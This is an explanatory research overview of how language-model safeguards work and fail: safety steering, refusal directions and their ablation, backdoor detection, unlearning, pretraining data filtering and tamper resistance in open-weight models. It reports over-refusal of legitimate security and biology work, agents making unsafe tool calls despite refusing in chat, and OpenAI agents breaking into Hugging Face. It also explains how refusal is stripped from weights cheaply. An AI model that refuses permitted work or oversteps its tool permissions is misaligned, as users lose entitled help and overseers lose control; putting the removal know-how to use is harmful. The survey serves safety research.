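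The table shows the percentage of harmful requests for which Llama-3.1-8B avoided an unsafe answer. Each category had 200 requests, and GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers. In this test, the researchers gave SafeSteer, an earlier method, the category of each request.

| Category | No steering | Difference in means | SafeSteer | CAM-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 71.5 | 79.0 | 91.0 | 90.5 |
| Drugs | 60.5 | 85.0 | 71.5 | 93.0 |
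| Financial crime | 62.5 | 86.5 | 79.0 | 91.0 |
| Privacy | 77.0 | 94.0 | 90.5 | 92.0 |
| Self-harm | 86.5 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 97.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.5 | 90.5 | 75.5 | 98.0 |
| Violence | 60.5 | 85.5 | 76.0 | 87.5 |
| Average | 72.4 | 87.1 | 81.8 | 92.7 |

CAM-Steer raised the average by 20 points, but simply adding a difference in means achieved almost three-quarters of that gain. Safety steering can also make a model less safe. SafeSteer lowered the rate for sexual content from 88.5% to 75.5%, and another method, CAST, lowered the average to 69.1%. CAM-Steer had the highest average on Qwen and Gemma models too, and the highest overall score on requests that combined two to five kinds of harm.

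A model that refused everything would score 100% on this measure, so the result means little without a test on harmless requests. Wang and colleagues ran six such tests, including one for over-refusal, and report that CAM-Steer largely preserves the models' usefulness.

### Steering an agent

All of these tests graded text. An agent can also do harm through the tools it calls, for example by making a wire transfer, and a model that refuses in chat may still do so. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues wrote requests from finance, healthcare, education and law, each in three versions: a plain chat message, a message to a model with tools, and a message with tools and added pressure to comply. They used fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected patient data or left out a required approval.

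The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused in chat, and how many of those refused requests it answered with an unsafe call when it had tools and no added pressure. The refusal signal is the activation's projection on the refusal direction, and AUC is the chance that this signal is lower in a case with an unsafe call than in one without. The last column comes from an experiment that reset the signal to its value in the chat version.

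| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call despite refusal in chat | AUC | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 0.81 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 0.76 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 0.86 | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 0.79 | 90% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 0.77 | 34% |

In four of the five models, the refusal signal was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weak signal predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the signal helped much less than that would suggest. For most of the unsafe calls it prevented, every model made no call instead of a safe one. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

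The researchers also steered the models along the refusal direction at a range of strengths.

| Model and strength | Unsafe calls on harmful requests | Cost on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, weak | from 27% to 17% | no loss of tool use |
| Command-R, moderate | from 12% to 4% | over-refusal rose from 3% to 18% |
| Qwen, strongest with coherent text | from 54% to 24% | tool use fell from 66% to 48% |
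| Gemma, strongest with coherent text | from 12% to 4% | lost 82% of tool calls |
| Mistral and Llama, strong | nearly all gone | lost 87% to 90% of tool calls |

Weak steering can help a little with few side effects, but no strength prevented nearly all the unsafe calls without making the agent much less useful or its text incoherent. A safety reminder in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, also reduced the gap between chat and tools. It cut the rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 37% to 11% in Llama, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

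The steering might have worked better with a better direction. Gupta and colleagues chose the layer where harmful and harmless requests differed most, which was more than 80% of the way through each model, although steering usually works best in the middle layers. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the direction made the models refuse more often, so it can't have been simply a refusal direction. They also steered every request by the same amount, while CAM-Steer steers only when the activation looks unsafe. However, nobody has yet shown that CAM-Steer would keep an agent's tool calls safe.

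### Switching off backdoors

Someone who downloads a model may also want to steer it for their own protection. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means someone has removed their refusal direction. Most come from individuals, and Harabor and colleagues ask how a user could tell if one of these people had also added a backdoor.

In their steering experiments, on models with up to 8 billion parameters, the direction that did better than random ones was derived from the trigger. A user wouldn't know the trigger, so the results are not very reassuring.

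Finding the trigger is difficult too. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour by using gradient descent to learn steering vectors that produce it. They then compared these vectors with the features of a sparse autoencoder to find out what the trigger means. If the trigger is the year 2028, for example, the vector should resemble a feature for that year. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested a range of methods and found that some could detect that a model had a backdoor, but none could reliably reveal what it was.

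A user who has both a fine-tuned model and the original can compare them. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its original version, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors that researchers had planted. The auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger, but does need the weights of both models.

### Why reading can succeed where steering fails

A probe can detect a behaviour from anything that accompanies it, but steering has to change a cause of the behaviour. Suppose a trigger in the prompt raises two entries of an activation from 0 to 2, and later layers start the hidden behaviour if the first entry is above 1. No later layer uses the second entry. A probe on the second entry detects the trigger perfectly, but ablating that direction only changes (2, 2) to (2, 0). The behaviour still starts because the first entry is still above 1.

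Now suppose the later layers start the behaviour if either entry is above 1. A probe still needs only one of them, but steering has to remove both, because either (2, 0) or (0, 2) is enough to start it. Safety refusal may work this way, since Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that control it.

A direction may also affect more than one behavior. In the agent study, 73% to 100% of the tool calls that models made on harmful requests were unsafe, so a signal for whether the model will call any tool would predict unsafe calls well on those requests. Steering along that signal would also stop harmless calls, as happened at high strengths.

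Steering can fail even along a direction that the model uses for the right concept, because it can produce activations that later layers handle in unexpected ways. Hewitt accepts that concepts can be easy to read out of a model but warns that a network may respond to any intervention "in a complex way". Reading avoids this problem because it leaves the activations unchanged.

A developer who trusts a probe more than the matching steering vector can use the probe without steering. When the probe flags a problem, the system around the model can stop the answer, block the tool call or ask a person to check it. A false alarm then causes a delay or the loss of one answer, while a bad steering vector can affect every answer.

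### Monitors and open weights

These safeguards work only if whoever runs the model chooses to use them. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can add probes and safety steering, and users can check a downloaded model to protect themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have made such checks easier by publishing their training code and ready-made NLAs for popular open models.

But a probe is a separate calculation on the activations, and CAM-Steer is extra code that runs during the computation, so neither is part of the weights. A developer can publish them with the model and recommend using them, but anyone who wants harmful answers can run the model without them.

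## Why can refusal be removed from open-weight models?

Safety training makes a model refuse by changing its weights, so a downloaded model still refuses, even though it runs without the developer's monitors. But people who hold the weights can edit them, and they can often remove most refusals with little effect on the model's other abilities.

Refusal can be removed because safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but puts little pressure on it to lose the knowledge needed to answer them. The model acquires most of its knowledge, including knowledge that could help someone do harm, earlier, when it first learns to predict text.

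### Knowing, recognising and declining

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tests models on WMDP, a benchmark of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models refuse some questions when they have to write out the answer, but answer the same questions in multiple-choice form, which leaves no room for a refusal. This is only partial evidence that the models still have the knowledge they refuse to share, because choosing a letter takes less knowledge than explaining something.

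Refusal seems to have two parts: recognising that a request is harmful and declining it. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that the two parts rely on separate directions. When a manipulative prompt stops a model from refusing, the model may still represent the request as harmful.

*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) separates recognising harm from refusing in another way. Its models pass each text through the same layers several times. With only two passes, one model distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones as well as it did with the full number, but the gap between its refusal rates for the two shrank to 78% of its usual size. With a single pass, all three models lost much more of this gap than of their ability to detect harm, although many of the answers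 were too garbled to be counted.

### One direction in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced refusal to one direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models. The models came from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction made them refuse far fewer and often give unsafe answers. They also refused harmless requests when the direction was added. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

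Arditi and colleagues also made the change permanent by editing the weights. On another set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen models complied with 78% to 84%, up from less than 10% before the edit. The edited Llama 2 models complied with only 4% to 23% with their standard system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, but 61% to 80% without it. The person running an open-weight model chooses the system prompt, so the higher figures better indicate how often they could get the model to comply.

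The table shows test scores before and after the edit for the largest model in each family.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
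| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |

Only the TruthfulQA score fell in every case. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

The paper also reports some evidence that models use this direction when nobody edits them. Some strings of characters make a chat model comply when a user adds them to a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string shifted the model's attention from the request to the string, and the refusal signal fell to about the level of a harmless request. A random string of the same length left the signal high. The test covered only one string on one small model, but it suggests that some text attacks and some edits to the weights exploit the same weakness.

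The signal may be so compact because the model uses it so early. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a chat model that doesn't reason in writing has to decide whether to refuse before its first word. Safety training teaches the model to open its reply in the same way for requests as different as malware and fake news, and one shared signal would be a simple way to do that. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it.

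Arditi and colleagues did not think their finding substantially changed the risk from open models, since people could already remove safeguards by fine-tuning. But it made removal simpler, and the computing cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. Hadley (2026) reports in *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in a counterterrorism journal, that by July 2026 researchers had shown targeted removal in Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters.

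### What later work corrected

Arditi and colleagues presented their result as proof that a direction controlling refusal exists, but left open what it represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues later found many directions that control refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues found that removing the directions for safety refusal barely affected a model that had been told to refuse everything.

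*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal. Each has its own direction, and the directions for safety and content policy are closer to each other than to those for requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. But steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of sparse autoencoder features shared by all the categories, while other features shape how the model words each kind of refusal.

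The refusal signal also overlaps with abstention, where a model declines to answer for lack of knowledge rather than for safety, for example when a question has no known answer. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), steering five models away from abstention raised their rate of harmful responses from at most 3% to between 36% and 94%. Steering along random directions raised it to at most 6%. A developer who steers a model to be less hesitant about factual questions could therefore weaken its safeguards by accident.

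Adding the direction is less reliable in some newer models, so the claim that a single direction is enough to produce refusal does not hold equally well for every model. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, the study of agents' tool calls, adding it to Qwen3-14B at the strength Arditi and colleagues had used made the model refuse only 33% of harmless requests. At one and a half times that strength, the model refused 53%, but 18% of its outputs were broken. At twice the original strength, 91% were broken.

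### What happens in agents

In December 2026, Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues tested whether removing refusal also works in agents (*Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*). They steered models from four open-weight families with different designs and ran them on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents.

Steering reduced the models' refusal rates on harmful tasks from between 29% and 85% to between 0% and 3%. After steering, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B completed 73% of these tasks. The models' general knowledge, tool-calling accuracy and knowledge of hazardous procedures stayed largely the same. Three of the four model families also kept their resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. This resistance seems to depend at least partly on something other than the refusal direction.

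The results show that refusal could be removed without removing the ability to do the tasks, but they don't measure how much more harm people will do with these models. The 73% is one steered model's completion rate, not its increase over the original. Even with almost no refusals, about a quarter of the tasks failed. AgentHarm also uses simulated tools, whereas a real fraud has to deceive a victim and get past banks and other defences.

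Many unmodified agents also carry out harmful tasks. In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024), the original model refused all 28 harmful requests in chat but completed 18 of them when it had tools. After refusal-vector ablation, it refused or otherwise failed on only two. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that four open-weight models fully refused only 58% to 72% of direct malicious requests. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate real phones, four of the five tested agents almost never refused and completed at least 78% of the misuse tasks. Removing refusal adds little for tasks like these, because the original model already complies.

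Uplift is a better measure of danger. Hadley defines it as how much a model provides beyond what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources. Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley directs, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Two of the models, publicly available versions without safeguards, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. About a third of the answers across all 27 models gave meaningful uplift, so the problem isn't limited to modified models. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated reason for a request changed from causing harm to doing research.

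The organisation has also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used AI as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. That count covers AI tools in general, so it doesn't measure the harm from models without refusals. It also doesn't show that the attacks would have failed without AI.

### Where reasoning models decide to refuse

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In these models, the point where a refusal becomes much more likely than an answer could come before the reasoning, during it or at the end.

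Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether models decide to refuse before they reason. They had four open models write five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers for each chain, then scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the decision came before the reasoning, answers to the same prompt would vary about as much within one chain of thought as across all five. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores.

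| Model | Across all chains of thought | Within one chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The spread shrank in all four models, so what a model writes while reasoning affects whether it refuses. In GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning almost completely determined whether it refused.

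The researchers then chose, for each of two models, 32 prompts whose outcome depended strongly on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and let the model continue from there ten times. In the Llama model, which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence often determined the outcome. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could consistently lead to opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety rules, the outcome became clear more gradually. The two models differ in size as well as training, so we can't tell from this comparison which caused the difference.

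Ablating a refusal direction made all four models more compliant, but less reliably than it does in models that don't reason in writing. It also typically lowered the four models' scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, measured how much the written reasoning contributes to refusal in the same Llama model.

| Condition | Refusals that steering reversed |
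|---|---|
| Original chain of thought kept in place | 39% |
| Chain of thought removed | 70% |
| New chain of thought written during steering | 94% |

The 94% figure is closer to what someone running a steered model would see, because they would normally let it write new reasoning. In the 39% condition, the model answers after reading reasoning that it wrote without steering and that already leads towards a refusal, so the lower figure is weak evidence that reasoning models are well protected against steering. The new reasoning retained 48% of the effect after the researchers turned steering off, so the text itself carries part of the decision.

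This evidence comes from one model with 8 billion parameters. But Siu and colleagues found that refusal also collapsed in GPT-OSS-120B, another model that reasons before it answers. Written reasoning can make a simple intervention less effective without giving the model lasting protection.

### Why people change refusal for legitimate reasons

Models also refuse harmless requests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, an open-weight model, complied with 87.7% of clearly harmless requests and 70.8% of harmless requests that could look suspicious. Beam had the best balance between safety and helpfulness among the open-weight models in the report's comparison.

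Refusals are a particular problem for people who defend computer systems, because their work looks like an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* reports that models refused 43.8% of requests to make systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. Models refused more often when users said they had permission for the work. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), five of seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a software flaw, including 157 lower-risk requests for a demonstration. The other two complied with many requests but barely distinguished between lower and higher risk.

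After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face analysed data from the incident with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) describes fears that restrictions on security work could drive customers of US companies to Chinese competitors. But GLM-5.2 refused a larger share of direct malicious requests than any other model in the K2-Horizon comparison, so a model can be useful to defenders without complying with every request.

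Biologists have similar problems. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, models refused 7% to 74% of routine research tasks, and nearly every model refused routine tasks more often than tasks the company had designed as threats. Many of these refusals came from the service around the model. GPT-5.5's service blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4% after working on them. Editing a model's refusal direction would not remove these outside filters, but running an open-weight model avoids them.

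Some refusals are meant to protect a government's views rather than anyone's safety. Researchers steered Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B to stop refusing politically sensitive questions. It still refused harmful requests from JailbreakBench and did nearly as well as before on general tests. This fits the finding that different categories of refusal have partly distinct directions, and shows that someone can remove censorship without removing every safeguard. The method can also add refusals on chosen topics, so a government or company could use it to create censorship.

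Safety researchers also use models without refusals, such as to test defences against such models. Few of these uses require a model that complies with everything, but removing refusal broadly is easier than working out which refusals are mistaken.

### How far modified models have spread

Harabor and colleagues note that Hugging Face hosts more than 9,000 "abliterated" models, some with millions of downloads. The model count is based on names, so it misses modified models with other names and includes repackaged copies of the same model.

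10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tries to separate originals from copies. Between January 2024 and March 2026, it found 3,471 original models whose safeguards someone had removed by any method, including fine-tuning, and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. With merged models and datasets, the total was 12,360 repositories. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a different method and counted 11,598 uncensored models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The totals can't show how fast the number of uncensored models grew, because the studies counted different things.

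In 10a Labs' own data, however, releases of original models rose from about 89 a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards, once software had automated most of the work. At least 1,055 accounts released these models, and 61% of the accounts released only one.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as those built for fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve both legitimate and harmful ends, and general chatbots were the largest group overall. These figures don't measure how many people used the applications or what damage resulted.

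The copies also make modified models hard to withdraw. Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, often under other accounts or on other sites, and these remain available after someone deletes the original.

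## Can safeguards survive in a model anyone can edit?

A developer who finds a weakness in a hosted model can fix it for every user at once. After the weights are public, the developer can't recall downloaded copies, and people can run them without the developer's filters.

The person editing the model can also try as often as they like, because a failed edit uses only some time and computing and leaves the original copy intact. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of removing a safeguard, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The editor can then share the result, so a safeguard has to withstand the most skilled editor, not just a typical one.

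No known defence makes editing impossible. Developers can try to make safeguards hard to remove, or design the model to lose its abilities when someone tampers with it. They can also keep the model from learning dangerous material.

### Tying refusal to the recognition of harm

Recognising harm and refusing are partly separate in a model, and Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to join them in *HARC*. They first examined how manipulative prompts affect Llama-3.1-8B. Persona prompts weakened the refusal signal but not the harm signal, while reworded requests did the opposite. Requests disguised as code weakened both. With personas and rewording, both signals were strong again once the model was writing the harmful answer, but by then it was too late for the model to switch to refusing.

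HARC fine-tunes a model so that harmful requests activate both directions, at the end of the prompt and during the first 32 tokens of the answer. With p for the cosine between the activation and the harmfulness direction, and q for the cosine with the refusal direction, training on harmful requests reduces

max(0, 0.5 − p) + max(0, 0.5 − q)

If the harm cosine p is 0.6 and the refusal cosine q is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal and leaves the harm signal alone. On harmless requests, training pushes both cosines down to zero or below and keeps the model's answers close to those of the original model.

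A judge model rated the answers to four kinds of manipulative prompts. The harm score below is the average rating, from 0 to 1, not a share of requests. XSTest and CoCoNot measure over-refusal, and ability is the average score on five general tests.

| Model | Harm score | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on CoCoNot | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 → 0.09 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% | 0.668 → 0.670 |
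| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.13 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% | 0.714 → 0.717 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.62 → 0.06 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% | 0.793 → 0.795 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.52 → 0.15 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% | 0.798 → 0.785 |

HARC made all four models much safer against these prompts with little loss of ability, but over-refusal rose in the two larger models. Requests disguised as code remained a problem. On the smaller Llama model, their harm score fell only from 0.35 to 0.29, probably because there was hardly any harm signal for the training to strengthen.

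Chua and colleagues designed HARC to protect against people who can only send a model text. When they fine-tuned the protected Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples, about 160 were enough to restore its original behaviour. Ordinary refusal training failed after a similar number, while circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations for harmful text, remained partly effective until about 400. They think HARC is easy to undo because it changes only a small part of the activation space, which is also why it preserves the model's abilities.

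Other methods protect refusal specifically against directional ablation. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2025. Lei Yu and colleagues simulated the ablation during training, and Harethah Abu Shairah and colleagues used extended refusals, a form of fine-tuning that spreads the refusal signal. Both methods block steering-based attacks, even though the original direction is still in the model. But people can still remove refusal by fine-tuning.

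### Does a built-in edit last?

A developer could make a model safer by building steering into its weights instead of training it. GPT-6 Astra did something similar to stop Qwen from looping. Many people fine-tune open models for ordinary purposes, so such an edit would have to survive training that isn't meant to remove it.

In August 2026, Glass and colleagues tested this on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit removed refusal and another made answers shorter. They then trained the edited models further with one of two common methods, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers, and about 0.1% of the examples in this study were refusals. RLHF rewards answers that a separate model rates highly.

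| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Average length of a brief answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 108 tokens |
| After the edit | 6% | 61 tokens |
| After the edit and supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 69 tokens |
| After the edit and RLHF | 7% | 59 tokens |

Supervised fine-tuning restored most of the refusals, apparently because one training example in a thousand was a refusal. The training data contained little to discourage short answers, and the brevity edit kept its full effect in three of the five models. This suggests that an edit lasts until training works against it, although Glass and colleagues didn't test this by varying the share of refusals. The difference between the two training methods is harder to interpret because their data also differed.

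One might expect the training to have restored refusal by reversing the edit. To test this, let E be the change that the edit made to the weights and U the change that later training made. The share of the edit that training reversed is

−(U · E) / ‖E‖²

If the edit changed two weights by (−3, −4), training that adds (3, 4) reverses all of it, and the formula gives 1. Training that adds (4, −3) changes the weights by the same amount but reverses none of the edit, so the formula gives 0. In the experiments, the share of the edit reversed was never above 0.79%, even where refusal had fully returned, so the models must have recovered the behaviour in some other way, which the study doesn't identify.

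Finding a safety edit in the weights therefore doesn't confirm that it still works, so a developer has to test the model's behaviour again after each round of training. In this study, the edit had removed a safeguard, so the safer behaviour returned after further training. Glass and colleagues didn't test an edit that adds a safeguard, but the same process could work against one. If a user's training data contained the kind of answer the edit was meant to prevent, the model might start giving such answers again with the edit still in place, and the developer of an open-weight model may never hear about it.

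### Training against tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) developed a more direct method, TAR, which simulates tampering during training and adjusts the model so that its safeguards survive. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite two later studies in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model's text less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. They left TAR out of their experiments for these reasons and because it was resource-intensive and delicate to run.

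O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to shift its activations for harmful text at right angles to the original ones while keeping those for harmless text the same. They tested it both alone and with a related method that disturbs the model's activations during training to provoke unwanted behaviour, then trains against that behaviour. Further training on Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, so a user could remove this safeguard without meaning to. They also report that people could consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer.

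Safeguards that make a model lose its abilities under attack haven't solved the problem either. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines these "self-destructing" safeguards along with tamper-resistant ones, and concludes that current safeguards improve baseline safety but leave the harmful knowledge in the model.

### Does unlearning remove knowledge?

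If a model lacked dangerous knowledge, removing its refusals would matter much less. Retraining a large model without the dangerous text can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). Unlearning is an attempt to get the same result by briefly training a finished model further. Researchers often judge it by WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, on which a model without that knowledge should score about 25%.

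A model that scores low after unlearning may still have the knowledge. In their study of neurons, Shone and Dunlap also examined public models that had gone through unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the full text of each answer, instead of asking it to choose a letter. In this test, 14 of 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

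In several of these models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons made suppressed answers rank first again. With two of the unlearning methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. This kind of unlearning seems to work much like steering, and someone can undo it the same way. The methods with the lowest test scores seem to work more like a backdoor, with text about cybersecurity as the trigger that disrupts the model's computation.

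Asking a different question is sometimes enough to recover the knowledge. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which models passed standard tests of forgetting, but researchers could retrieve the information by rewording the questions or prompting the models strategically. These methods recovered facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (eSecurity Planet, 2026).

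Fine-tuning can also restore unlearned knowledge. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), "forgotten" information from news articles returned after 75 steps of training on a small part of the same material, but that training might have taught the model some of the facts again. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger avoided this problem in 2024 by training on some of the unlearned facts and testing on others that a model couldn't work out from them. Accuracy still returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, which is much better evidence that the knowledge had remained in the model. Even compressing a model can bring unlearned knowledge back, as Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025, and compressed copies of open models are common.

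Unlearning can end up mainly teaching a model to refuse, as *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes about its own method. The paper reports that the method cut Qwen3.5-4B's attack success rate on hazardous requests by 91.4%, but the model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. When hazardous knowledge did fall substantially, as in the small model Granite-4.2-3B, general knowledge fell with it.

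Unlearning can also do damage that the usual tests miss. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* points out that researchers often check for side effects with MMLU, which has few questions close to the removed topics. A model could lose much of its knowledge of harmless microbiology and still score well overall.

### Leaving the material out of training

O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats before training began. Their filter has two stages:

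1. A keyword search looks for terms taken from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data, and more than 90% of documents pass at this stage.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and removes those it rates as likely to contain the unwanted knowledge.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document the keyword search flags, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase.

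The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. They tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, after some corrections. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also tested the models without showing the answer options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers saw no loss in the filtered models' unrelated abilities.

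The filtered models also resisted tampering through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what safeguards added after training withstood. Training on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either. Changing the models' activations as they ran did raise multiple-choice scores, but it didn't help when the answer options were hidden, so it may only have made the models better at guessing.

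O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a few thousand more steps would add only a few hours. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. But such material may be getting easier to obtain. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) cites a finding from the same year that the outputs of other models, even ones with safeguards, can be used to train harmful abilities.

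A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with a search tool could read the results directly, so the model may add little.

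Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Two other groups removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data, and their models sometimes resisted manipulative prompts less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and warns that filtering is costly and error-prone.

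Teaching a model false information about biological threats didn't improve on filtering. It often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the invented text made them more familiar with the subject.

Filtering produces one model with fixed knowledge, so a developer who also wants a version for vetted biologists has to train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) introduces GRAM, which avoids this by adding small removable modules to every layer. When the training text is about virology, for example, only the virology module learns from it and the general weights stay fixed. The developer can later delete that module. With four modules, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible versions, and a developer could publish the one with all four removed.

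Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that deleting a GRAM module worked about as well as filtering the training data, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The two methods also resisted retraining on a small amount of malicious data about equally well. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could do with the knowledge, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in its Claude models. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

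Other researchers are pursuing similar ideas. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable parts of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their components for each token.

### How the defences compare

| Defence | What it resists | Cost in ability | Attempts to undo it |
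|---|---|---|---|
| HARC | manipulative prompts, except those disguised as code | almost none on general tests, but more over-refusal in large models | fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples succeeded |
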